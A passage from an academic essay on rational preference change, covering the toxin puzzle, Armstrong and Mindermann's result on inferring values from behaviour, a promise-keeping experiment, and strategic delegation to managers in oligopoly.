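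Most people think it rational to care whether you owe money to someone who has saved your life. By Broome's standard, keeping the fare and keeping the same sum when nobody has a claim to it are therefore different outcomes, and we may describe the traveller as someone who prefers to settle such debts. The toxin case is harder. The donor does not care whether anyone drinks the toxin, and this illness differs from any other only in that the drinker had resolved to bring it on. If sticking to a resolution is worth something in itself, we may describe her as having new values. If it isn't, she prefers health to sickness and is acting against that preference. Gauthier and MacIntosh disagree about closely related questions, so Broome's standard cannot independently settle their dispute.

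The philosopher James Dreier proposed a more permissive standard. As Mamou reports it, Maurice's distinction is legitimate if he actually cares about it, and we can find out by asking him to rank options he could never face together, such as mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome, but only if she could have stayed at home. Her preferences are as reasonable as his, but Dreier's question is about the wrong pair of options for her. To choose the right pair, we would already have to know what she cares about.

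Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description of everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot be used to establish which description is correct. This supports the view that choices alone don't determine values. It also suggests that anyone who calls some redescriptions illegitimate already believes in facts besides choices, either about what it is rational to want or about what the agent has in mind.

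### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about machines that try to infer what people want by watching them. If people were perfectly rational, their choices would reveal a good deal about their goals. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

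They call what the person wants her reward function, *R*, and the procedure that turns it into behaviour her planner, *p*. These correspond closely to a utility function and a decision rule. If π is her policy, a pair (*p*, *R*) fits the evidence when

*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Even so, for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner could simply produce π whatever the reward function was. The traveller's policy of paying rescuers and otherwise holding on to his money therefore fits all of these descriptions:

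- He wants only money, and he carries out plans that were worth adopting.
- He wants money and also wants to pay his rescuers, and he maximises.
- He wants nothing, and he behaves this way regardless.
- He wants to do, at each moment, exactly what he does at that moment, and he maximises.
- He hates doing exactly what he does, and he always chooses whatever he hates most.

Gauthier would choose the first description and MacIntosh the second. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the other three are not needlessly complicated, although almost anyone would reject them as absurd and would probably give that as the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program for a sensible pair can also compute the policy, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines will turn that policy into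 one of the absurd pairs, for instance by defining the reward as 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 otherwise. The absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing a sensible pair, so that it describes someone who hates a goal and pursues it by mistake, adds only two minus signs.

They also argue that sensible pairs are probably longer, because a sensible account of a real person has to include the details of her mistakes, such as how much an irrelevant number can raise the price she will pay for something, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture. Nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair, and lengths depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could be the shortest.

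The result is the best evidence that the question about the traveller has no deeper answer. If we could know what he would do in every possible situation and still not know whether his values or his rule had changed, there may be no fact about which one changed. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two scientific theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, and for making predictions it doesn't matter which we use.

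But we use descriptions of people to help them as well as to predict what they will do. Someone who wanted to do the traveller a favour would act differently if she thought he loved money than if she thought he hated it and kept acquiring it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever she does, under some reward function that fits the evidence she falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

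Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people have no particular values. They point out that we judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity are not enough to produce this agreement, we must share further assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions". These easily rule out the three absurd descriptions of the traveller, but they may not be able to decide between Gauthier's and MacIntosh's, since both describe a recognisable kind of person.

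### Four tests for the traveller

A realist thinks "new values" and "new rule" describe different people and seem equivalent only because the traveller has faced just one choice. In other situations, people who fit the two descriptions would act differently. Of the three travellers who pay, one posted a bond of 2,000, one adopted the rule "carry out plans that were worth adopting", and one came to value paying his rescuers at 2,000.

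Suppose the traveller learns, before he pays, that the driver works for a rescue service and would have had to pick him up anyway. The man with the bond still pays, because he would otherwise lose his 2,000. The man with the new value also pays, if he counts someone who was only doing his job as a rescuer. The man with the new rule pays if his rule treats a plan as worth adopting whenever it looked best at the time. If his rule uses Gauthier's 1994 test, he keeps the money, since he would have had a free ride if he had never committed himself. But the man with the new value would keep it too if he had come to care only about paying people who would otherwise have left him behind. So this case shows how someone's rule or value is worded, but not which of the two he has.

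Next, suppose that someone in the city offers the traveller a free pill that would undo the change. The equivalent for the man with the bond is an offer to return his 2,000 whatever he does, so he accepts and keeps the fare. The man with the new value refuses the pill because it would lead him to keep money that he wants the driver to have. The man with the new rule would like to be 1,000 richer, but he also refuses, because taking the pill would break his plan. If his rule allowed such tricks, a driver who foresaw the offer would have left him in the desert. The men with the new value and the new rule differ only over accidents, like the players whose letter the post office garbled. If a waiter were going to slip the pill into his coffee, the man with the rule would be glad of it, while the man with the value would dread it.

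The traveller might also have to choose what to pass on to an heir whose wealth matters to him as much as his own. If the heir will meet drivers who can read character, all three men want him to be someone who pays, and they don't care how he becomes one. But suppose the drivers in the heir's part of the desert rescue everybody. Then an heir who refuses to pay ends up with 1,000,000, and one who pays ends up with 999,000. The man with the bond and the man with the rule both want the heir to refuse, since neither has made a plan that covers him. The man with the new value counts a rescuer getting his fare as worth an extra 2,000, so he prefers an heir who pays. This assumes that he cares about rescuers in general. If his value is indexical, and he only wants to pay the people who rescue *him*, he will bring up an heir who refuses.

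Finally, a traveller who values paying his rescuer has a reason to arrange more rescues, which nobody would call gratitude. Suppose he can drive back into the desert at no risk and wait for another driver who charges 1,000. If paying a rescuer is worth a bonus of 2,000 to him, each trip leaves him 1,000 better off by his own values, so he should go back every day until he runs out of money or the trips become too much trouble.

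The odd result comes from the way we have written down his concern. We could have written it as a penalty of 2,000 for cheating a rescuer:

| | Paying | Refusing | Never needing rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for paying | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Penalty for cheating | 999,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Once he is in the city, the two versions are equivalent. Paying beats refusing by 1,000 in both, and the second pair of figures is the first pair minus 2,000, which a representation theorem treats as a mere change of zero point. But the final column is the same in both versions. With the penalty, another rescue would leave him 1,000 worse off, so he stays at home. Most people who care about paying their debts are like this, in that they don't borrow for the pleasure of repaying.

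The penalty version and the bond give the same payoffs in the city, so we need the pill to tell them apart. The man with the bond is glad to be released from it. Someone who minds cheating a rescuer will refuse a pill that would turn him into a cheat. But if he minds only *feeling* guilty, he should take it, since he could then keep the money without guilt.

The table gives the results for all four tests, assuming that each value concerns rescuers in general.

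| Situation | Bond | New rule | Bonus for paying | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver had to rescue him anyway | Pays | Depends on how the rule judges plans | Pays | Pays, if keeping the fare still counts as cheating |
| Free pill or release | Accepts | Declines, but would welcome an accident | Declines | Declines |
| Heir whom drivers will always rescue | Wants him to refuse | Wants him to refuse | Wants him to pay | Wants him to pay |
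| Chance of another rescue | Stays at home | Stays at home | Goes back | Stays at home |

So "he came to care about paying rescuers" is a substantial claim that could be false. Someone who thinks the question has no deeper answer can accept this and look for a different value that fits the man with the new rule. One that fits is a penalty for *deliberately breaking a worthwhile plan of one's own*. It covers only his own plans, so he doesn't mind what his heir does, and only deliberate breaches, so he welcomes an accident. Because it is a penalty and not a reward, he has no wish to go back to the desert.

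If the fare had been 500,000, the man with the rule would still have paid it, because the plan was worth 500,000 to him and staying in the desert was worth nothing. A penalty of 2,000 would not have been enough to produce the same choice. To match the rule in every case, the penalty has to be larger than any fare that was worth agreeing to, and it has to disappear whenever the plan was a bad one. The "value" is then the rule written as a utility function. Even if the rule is the simpler description, we can't infer that it is the true one unless we first exclude the absurd descriptions on other grounds, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that simplicity would favour them too.

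The sceptic seems right that no choice the man could make would separate this last pair of descriptions. Anyone who thinks they still differ has to look at how he reaches his decision, for instance whether he weighs the money against the plan at all. For the values people ordinarily have in mind, such as gratitude or concern for the driver, the realist is right, and the sceptic's argument works only because it includes values that nobody would normally think of.

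### Why people keep promises

The realist's method also works outside thought experiments. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Vanberg used it to compare two motives for keeping a promise. People might want to keep their word for its own sake, or they might dislike disappointing others, in which case a promise matters only because it raises someone's expectations. An earlier experiment by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg could not separate these motives, because the people who had made a promise were also the ones whose partners expected something from them.

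Vanberg recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, for six sessions of eight rounds each. In every round, the students exchanged short messages in pairs, without knowing which of them would later make a decision. The computer then picked one member of each pair as the "dictator". She could keep 14 euros and leave her partner with nothing, or choose "Roll", which gave her 10 euros and her partner a 5/6 chance of 12 euros. Rolling cost her 4 euros and gained her partner 10 on average. About 79% of the messages contained a promise to roll.

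Before the dictators decided, the computer gave half of them a new partner, chosen at random from another pair. The dictators knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the partners did not know about it. A partner who had been promised a roll therefore had the same hopes whether or not she was still paired with the person who promised it. If dictators only want to avoid disappointing people, they should treat both kinds of partner alike.

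Among dictators who had promised to roll, 73% did so when they kept their original partner, but only 54% did when they had a new partner who had received the same promise from somebody else. Vanberg also paid the dictators to guess what their partners expected, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average guesses were 0.80 with the original partner and 0.76 with the new one, which is not a statistically significant difference.

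In a second comparison, switched dictators who had made a promise to their first partner thought that a new partner expected more if she had received a promise from someone else (0.76) than if she had not (0.62). Yet this made little difference to how often they rolled (54% and 52%).

Expectations may still matter. Dictators who thought their partners expected a roll were more likely to roll, even after Vanberg controlled for promises and switching. This could be because they didn't want to disappoint anyone, or because people who intend to roll assume that others can predict it. Promises also leave much of the rolling unexplained, since about half of the dictators rolled for partners to whom they had promised nothing. But the experiment does show that making a promise to someone has its own effect, raising the rate of rolling by 19 percentage points.

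Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. He adds that they may still keep them to avoid guilt, if the guilt comes from breaking their word rather than from disappointing someone. The experiment did not include the pill test, so it cannot show whether the students minded breaking a promise or only how it would make them feel.

It also does not settle the disagreement between Gauthier and MacIntosh. A student who wanted only money but followed a rule of doing what she had said she would do would have behaved just like one who had come to value keeping her word. An economist would naturally call her motive a "preference", but that does not show which kind of student she is. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could let the computer occasionally override a dictator's choice to roll, much as the post office garbled the letter, and ask her whether she was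 pleased.

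## Whether the usefulness of a preference is a reason to have it

MacIntosh's theory requires a rational agent to want something because *wanting it* would be useful. Kavka thought that nobody could do this and remain fully rational. He refereed MacIntosh's 1992 paper on the subject, in which MacIntosh quotes and answers parts of the report. If Kavka is right, the stranded traveller may still acquire new values, but only by doing something to himself, and they will be a flaw in him rather than a rational response to his situation.

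### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's clearest case is the toxin puzzle, which he published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you need not drink it to be paid. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers 2010) reproduces the passage in which the billionaire stresses that the money will be in your account hours before the time to drink. You believe him, and you believe he can tell what you intend.

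Many people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, and the billionaire asks only that you intend tonight to drink it tomorrow afternoon. But it is hard to form that intention when you know that by then you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Reminding yourself of the money does not help, because getting it does not depend on whether you drink.

The toxin puzzle has the structure of deterrence but is simpler, because nobody makes a threat and only the drinker suffers. A defender whose threat works never has to carry it out, but anyone who intends at midnight to drink the toxin still has to decide the next day whether to drink it.

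In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka uses the case to argue against Gauthier's earlier principle that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. Kavka thinks that once you have somehow formed the intention and received the money, it would plainly be irrational to drink, so the principle must be false. He calls this argument conclusive, but it can't be conclusive against Gauthier, who accepts that you should drink.

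Kavka has a second argument that does not depend on how people react to the toxin. If a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone with a trait that all agree is irrational, other people might have good reason to acquire the trait, but it would be no more rational than before. This is a problem for MacIntosh too, since he thinks a preference can become rational because it is useful to have. He has to rely on his claim that a useful change of terminal values, unlike an irrational trait, violates no standard of rationality.

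Having the intention still pays if the billionaire can detect it only imperfectly. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector and puts the accuracy of present methods at 70 to 80% for both true and false statements. At 75% accuracy, someone who says she intends to drink collects an average of $750,000 if she is telling the truth and $250,000 if she is lying, so having the intention is worth an extra $500,000.

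### Wanting to drink and wanting to want to

The million dollars may be a reason to want to drink the toxin, or only a reason to want to have that desire. An object-given reason for a desire is a fact about the thing you desire, such as that a cold drink would quench your thirst. An attitude-given reason is a fact about having the desire, such as that somebody will pay you for it. Parfit, who called attitude-given reasons "state-given", argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that they are really reasons to want to have the desire, and to bring it about if we can. On his view, the money gives you a reason to take a pill that would make you want to drink the toxin, but no reason to want to drink it.

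Wanting to want something is different from wanting it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a man called Giang who values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects his preferences to shift if he spends more time with his friend Gail, so he has a good reason to see more of her, but he has not yet found anything to like about frivolity.

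Pamela Hieronymi offers an explanation of the difference in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005). To intend to do something is to have settled whether to do it, so a reason for the intention has to bear on whether to do it. The illness bears on whether to drink the toxin, but the money does not, because drinking has no effect on whether you get it. The money bears on whether the intention would be good to have, and you can be sure that it would be without having decided to drink.

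Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen show in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004) that the distinction is harder to draw than it seems. If a demon will punish us unless we admire him, we have an excellent reason to admire him, yet this does not make him admirable. The threat is a fact about the demon as well as about our admiration, because he has the property of being someone who will punish us if we don't admire him. Likewise, the toxin has the property of being a drink that a person can earn a million dollars by intending to drink. Christian Piller goes further in *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006) and argues that the advantages of having a preference can be real reasons for it.

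MacIntosh discusses the simplest form of the objection, which he credits to the philosopher Howard Sobel. A good argument that something is true leads a rational person to believe it, and a good argument that something is preferable leads her to prefer it. So a good argument that *preferring* to drink is preferable should lead her to prefer having that preference, but not to prefer drinking itself. MacIntosh replies that in situations like the toxin puzzle, showing that the preference would be preferable *is* showing that drinking is preferable. He thinks these situations prove that the value of a thing and the value of wanting it cannot always vary independently.

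The toxin puzzle does not seem to prove that the value of wanting to do something carries over to doing it. Someone who agrees with Parfit can say without contradiction that drinking the toxin is bad and that wanting to drink it is worth a million dollars. The puzzle shows only that it would be convenient if the value carried over. MacIntosh complained that Gauthier seemed to treat a claim as true because its truth would be useful, and MacIntosh's own argument is open to the same complaint here.

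MacIntosh does better when he relies on his view of value. If things are preferable only relative to what somebody wants, no fact about the toxin could make a new preference about it mistaken. He also tries to persuade people who think that some things are objectively better than others. In the deterrence case, he says, they must agree that it is objectively good for the defender to prefer retaliation, and since we can rightly prefer only what is preferable, retaliation must be preferable too. But they can reply that retaliation is terrible, so a preference for it is mistaken, however many lives the preference saves.

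MacIntosh's fallback is that if the money is only a reason to acquire the preference, the agent can acquire the preference by some other process and subtract the cost. Suppose a hypnotist charges $10,000 and you would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness. You would still come out $985,000 ahead. This is enough for his conclusion that a rational agent may exchange one terminal value for another, but he gives up the further claim that the agent's new value is itself a response to reasons.

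### Why it should matter whether we get what we want

In his report, Kavka raises a related objection. On MacIntosh's theory, the justification for a preference may have nothing to do with the qualities of the thing preferred. You want to drink the toxin because wanting to drink it served your desire for money, and you may have acquired that desire because it served an earlier one, and so on. Kavka asks why we should care about getting what we want unless our basic preferences are at some point based on features of the things we want.

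MacIntosh answers that to have a basic preference for something is simply to care whether it comes about. The regress ends with the preferences you were born with, which have no justification and need none. You may keep them as long as having different ones would not serve them better. If one person is born liking chocolate and another is born liking anything but chocolate, both preferences are reasonable, because each will lead the person who has it to look for what he likes.

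He also does not think objective value would help. A person can believe that something is good without caring about it, so even if some things really are better than others, that alone would not explain why they matter to her. Features of things still have a place in his theory, because the drinker changes her preferences to get the million dollars, which she wants for what it is or what it will buy.

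These answers stop the regress, but they explain why our preferences *do* matter to us better than why they *should*. Once the drinker's preferences have changed, she cares about drinking the toxin. If a friend asks her what is good about drinking it, she can only say that she earned a million dollars by intending to, and that she likes the idea. A chocolate lover can at least mention the taste. MacIntosh would say that the taste, too, is only a property that some people happen to like. Anyone who finds the chocolate lover's answer better probably thinks, like Kavka, that reasons for wanting things come from the things themselves.

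### Changing oneself and being open to change

Kavka allows that a rational person can end up wanting to retaliate or to drink the toxin, but not just by seeing that it would be useful to want this. He compares someone who needs such an intention to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college, hoping to pick up the habits of his hard-working classmates. The student treats himself as an object for outside influences to mould. Kavka's 1987 book suggests that a defender who needs to become irrational in the right way might try reading Gauthier.

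A defender who sets out to acquire the intention to retaliate takes an unusual risk, because he may become someone who kills on purpose. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang takes the same kind of risk, whereas a driver who speeds to the hospital with a sick passenger risks killing somebody by accident. Kavka considers whether bluffing might be safer, and replies that the defender can bluff and try to change at the same time, so that he still has the bluff if the change fails. When the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

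MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person would not need the college or the gang. He calls a change "direct" if recognizing that it is appropriate is enough to cause it, and "voluntary" if it happens because the person wants it to. Beliefs normally change directly but not voluntarily. Someone who sees rain doesn't have to work out how to make herself believe it is raining, and MacIntosh finds it no more mysterious for her preference to change when she sees that the change would serve her.

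The toxin looks like a hard case for this view, because nausea will be just as unpleasant after the change. MacIntosh replies that people can prefer unpleasant things. A religious penitent may want to suffer because he thinks suffering is fitting for a sinner, and he would not want it to become pleasant. MacIntosh also considers the worry that one preference cannot change without many others. If you learn that the people you hated for robbing you didn't do it, your feelings about them and their friends may all change at once. But those feelings change because you have learned something about the people, so the example does not show that your feelings could change in the same way because someone offered to pay you.

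MacIntosh agrees that whether real people can change like this is an empirical question. Someone who knows that she cannot come to want to drink the toxin would be foolish to sign a contract for a house, counting on the million dollars to pay for it. He regards her inability as an excusable limit on her rationality, whereas Kavka thinks she cannot form the intention *because* she is rational. Both accounts fit the fact that most of us would fail to earn the money, so the puzzle doesn't show which is correct.

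### Three kinds of corruption

Kavka says that a good person who makes himself willing to retaliate corrupts himself. MacIntosh distinguishes three things this could mean.

1. The hypnotist leaves her preferences alone and gives her a tendency to drink in spite of them.
2. He adds a desire to drink, which she will act on even though the rest of what she wants outweighs it.
3. He changes her preferences or beliefs so thoroughly that drinking is what she wants most, all things considered.

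MacIntosh agrees that the first two changes would make her irrational. Lewis similarly thinks it is rational only in a minimal sense to act on an implanted desire that clashes with one's other desires. MacIntosh also agrees that the third change would make her irrational if it affects her beliefs, for example by making her think the toxin is good for her. He disagrees only when her beliefs stay accurate and her preferences change as a whole.

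To call this woman corrupt, he says, we need a standard that she fails to meet. Kavka offers only her previous preferences, and by those preferences she was right to replace them. This answer is incomplete, because even if she was right to make herself want to drink, her previous preferences still make it a mistake for her to drink. Kavka says that she is rational when she arranges the change and irrational when she acts on it. He finds this odd but not incoherent, since people are often rational at one time and irrational at another.

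Kavka also has a different standard for the moral case. He thinks the corrupted defender gives "grossly mistaken weights" to certain reasons, and that this would be a mistake whatever the defender used to prefer. MacIntosh can reject this standard only by denying that reasons have a correct weight independent of what the agent wants or originally wanted.

Thomas Nagel thought the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because a justified act leaves one's integrity intact. Kavka answers that a person can also lose virtue through a process that he was right to start. He imagines three people who could each prevent a disaster by corrupting themselves. One refuses, and we suspect that he cares too much about his own purity. Another succeeds, and we wonder how good he was to begin with. A third tries as hard as he can and fails, and Kavka thinks we admire him most.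 An equally awkward result is that it may be wrong for a defender who is already willing to retaliate to reform.

### Doing right and becoming worse

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit adapts an idea of Schelling's to illustrate rational irrationality. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He soon tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Since the man no longer responds to threats, the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit thinks it was rational to take the drug, but that what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational.

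This shows that good reasons for entering a state do not always make the state rational. It does not show that MacIntosh's defender is irrational, because the defender's attitudes, unlike the drugged man's, make sense together. The deterrence case needs a separate argument, which Lewis gives. He thinks it can be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to retaliate, both morally and as a way of serving one's ends. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so he can approve of one and condemn the other.

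It is harder to judge the person. Lewis imagines officers who formed the intention because it was the best way to protect their country. They are great patriots, but they are also ready to massacre millions of people purely for revenge. Most of the victims would be people who never chose the enemy government that rules them. Lewis thinks the officers are a mixture of good and evil, and that only someone who had to send them to heaven or hell would need a single verdict on them. Good people who deliberately corrupted themselves are even simpler to describe, because they were good at first and evil afterwards.

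Lewis compares them with someone who gives the Devil his soul in exchange for the salvation of seven others. This person has made the greatest possible sacrifice, and has also become a damned soul who hates God. One might object that he is not really damned, because damnation depends on how a person came to be as he is. Lewis answers "Small comfort!", since the man is exactly like the other damned souls in every other respect. This is also a good reply to MacIntosh's suggestion that a defender remains moral if she reasoned her way from moral values to her new ones.

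Lewis did not think any of this applied to actual nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left or whether a counterattack might stop the war, so he could never knowingly choose pointless revenge. Lewis also thought an intention to retaliate only if it would be right was frightening enough to deter anyone. Kavka was less confident, because he wanted a deterrent that would work even against a reckless future leader, and he thought a government might recognise such a leader too late to change its policy.

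### Old values, new values or both

A change of preferences can be rational only by some standard. The toxin drinker would approve of the change by her old values, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness, and also by her new ones. Her old and new values conflict only over whether she should drink the toxin once she has the money. MacIntosh judges that choice by the values she has at that moment, while Kavka judges it by the ones she gave up.

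Pettigrew's book is about this kind of conflict in ordinary life. Aneri has to choose between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her present values, and joining the police, which doesn't. She knows that police work would probably make her value conformity more, and that it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose conservation work scores 80 and police work 40 by her present values, but police work would score 81 by the values she would acquire there. She should choose conservation if she judges by her present values, but the police if she judges each job by the values she would have in it.

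Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the later Aneri has weight *w*, police work scores

40(1 − *w*) + 81*w* = 40 + 41*w*,

which is more than 80 only if *w* is above 0.976. So a small gain in how well the job suits her later self is a weak reason to take it, unless her present values count for almost nothing.

Two of his other cases show why neither present nor future values seem enough to settle a choice. Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, she will wish she had, so she cannot decide by asking which choice she will later be glad of. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he expects that when he retires he will want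 his children to have the money. Signing would protect his present values against his later ones, whereas the defender gives up a value in order to serve it.

If the toxin drinker acts on a weighted average of her old and new values, she needs a stronger new desire to drink. Suppose that drinking is worse than not drinking by 10 on her old values and better by *d* on her new ones. If her old values still have a weight of 0.25 in the afternoon, she will drink only if 0.75*d* is more than 2.5, so *d* must be more than about 3.3. If she knows this about herself, a weaker desire will not earn her the million dollars. The more weight she gives her old values, the stronger the new desire must be, and if she gives them all the weight, no new desire will be strong enough.

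Economists usually represent the situation of an agent who expects to change as a decision tree that gives her options, probabilities and utilities at each point. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn (2009) argues that these models leave out information needed to decide what she should do. He tries to show that the same tree can fit two stories that call for different choices.

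Spohn's first pair of stories is about changes of belief. In one, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 to him if he has it and −2 if he does not, and going without is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he does not. A free test has a 50% chance of telling him for certain whether he has it. In the other, a traveller's train leaves either early or late. He will lose three hours if he goes to the station too soon and miss the train if he goes too late. If he does not write both times down, there is a 50% chance that by morning he will remember only one and feel sure of it. Spohn gives both stories the same numbers, but the patient should take the test and the traveller should write down the times.

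The numbers do not really fit the traveller, because they make every later conviction true. That is correct for the test, but a man who has forgotten one of the times at random will be wrong half the time. After this correction, taking the test is worth 1 on average, compared with 0 for going straight to treatment, while forgetting is worth −1, compared with 0 for writing the times down. The agent can therefore use his present probabilities to work out which later state of mind he should trust.

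Spohn's second pair of stories is about preferences and does not have this flaw. In one, a beautiful brochure has made someone want a holiday that costs €3,000. He can resolve to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants it. In the other, someone about to walk down a street of souvenir sellers does not want their goods. He can ignore the sellers, or listen and perhaps change his mind. Each man values the option he now prefers at 1 and the alternative at 0, and keeping an open mind has an even chance of reversing his preference. Many people would sleep on the holiday but ignore the sellers.

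Neither the men's present values nor their future ones explain this difference. By his present values, each man gets 1 from keeping his preference and 0.5 from keeping an open mind, so he should close his mind in both stories. By the values he will have when he chooses, he gets 1 either way. Any average that gives his present values some weight also favours closing his mind. Spohn concludes that the answer depends on whether the person judges the later point of view better or worse than his present one. People's judgement about expensive holidays usually improves after a night's sleep, but not after talking to a persistent salesman. Spohn does not say how to build such judgements into a decision rule.

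Before he changes, a defender who hates harm may think that someone who wants to retaliate sees things less clearly than he does, and still have an excellent reason to become such a person, because his enemy will notice the change. This is close to what Kavka means by corruption. On MacIntosh's theory, he has no grounds for that judgement, provided that his new preferences are coherent and he acquired them because they served his old ones.

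## Whether a bargaining advantage requires different values

A defender who comes to want retaliation gains nothing from it unless his enemy notices. It is less clear whether the enemy must notice what the defender wants or only what he is going to do. If the enemy responds only to what the defender is going to do, new values are just one of several ways to get the benefit. Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem in business, where an employee has the unusual wants and the employer profits from them without changing his own values.

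### Hiring someone who wants something else

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and decide at the same time how much to make. If they make *q*₁ and *q*₂, each unit sells for 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. A firm that expects its rival to make *q*₂ earns the most by making (12 − *q*₂)/2. When both do this, each makes 4 units and earns 16.

One owner now hires a manager who values each unit sold at 3 on top of its price. The manager produces (15 − *q*₂)/2 units, which is 1.5 more than the owner would have produced against the same rival. If the rival knows about the manager, it cuts back, and they end up with the manager producing 6 units and the rival 3. The price falls to 3, but the owner earns 18.

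| Managers | Outputs | Price | First owner earns | Second owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both care only about profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First has a bonus of 3, and the rival knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| First has a bonus of 3, and the rival does not know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both have a bonus of 2.4, and both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The bonus raises an owner's profit only if the rival sees it. If both owners use one, each does best to set it at 2.4, and both earn less than if neither had used it. An owner who then went back to an ordinary manager alone would earn even less, only 10.24 against a rival who kept the bonus.

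In 1985, John Vickers analysed managers with a taste for output. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied contracts that reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If the weight on profit is α, the manager treats a unit cost of *c* as α*c*. The example needs a bonus on output because profit and revenue are identical when there are no costs. Outputs and profits are the same as in the example if each unit costs 3 to make and sells for 15 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. If only one owner uses such a contract, he should then pay his manager on revenue alone. If both do, each should put a weight of 0.2 on profit. The contract need not cost the owner anything extra, since he can adjust the manager's basic pay so that the total matches what the manager could earn elsewhere.

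An owner who knew what demand would be could get his 18 more simply, by publicly ordering the manager to make 6. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners write contracts before they know the state of the market. Without that uncertainty, they say, there would be no good reason to ignore contracts that fix the quantity. A manager with different incentives can adapt to the market while remaining predictably aggressive. His wants therefore help the owner by shaping what he will do in circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

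The kind of manager an owner should want depends on how the firms compete. If they sell slightly different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner should pay his manager to keep sales *low*, because a manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too. Suppose a firm that charges *p* against a rival's price of *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r*. If both managers maximize profit, they charge 4 and each firm earns 32. If both owners choose the best penalty on sales, about 0.55 a unit, prices rise to 4.36 and each firm earns about 33.3. Both owners gain by employing managers who don't share their aims, while customers pay higher prices.

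### When the owner is the manager

Once the rival has settled on making 3, the first owner is tempted to go back on his arrangement, because his best output is now 4.5, which would earn him 20.25 instead of 18. He could quietly tell the manager to ignore the bonus, and a rival who suspects this will not cut back in the first place. An owner who runs the firm himself faces the same temptation if he has only adopted a rule of making 6, but not if he has come to care about sales for their own sake. This is why MacIntosh thinks a commitment has to change what an agent wants.

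Merging the owner and the manager also has a drawback. While they are separate, the owner, who cares only about profit, can check whether the manager is still worth employing and dismiss him if he isn't. An owner who has turned himself into the manager may keep flooding the market after the rival has closed down because, like MacIntosh's defender, he no longer has a reason to change back.

A change in values is also harder to show other people than a contract. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, arguing that contracts last for years and rivals would learn about them from repeated dealings.

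Economists have also studied preferences that evolution selects and nobody chooses. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992. People in their model act on whatever preferences they have, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference for repaying both good and bad treatment in kind can then spread, as long as others can see who has it.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the idea in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) by allowing any preferences to appear. If people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient. If they cannot, it has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could get a higher material payoff by changing only their own behaviour.

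In the example of the two firms, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make 4. A newcomer who secretly loves sales earns 13.75 while everyone else earns 16, so the taste for sales dies out. If preferences are visible, the newcomer earns 18 and the taste spreads. But a population of sales-lovers earning 11.52 each isn't stable either. Newcomers could make 4.8 against sales-lovers and 3 against each other, earning 18 in the second case. An agent that was indifferent between all outcomes could behave this way, since anything it did would maximise its preferences. It would prosper because of how it acted, without having any particular values.

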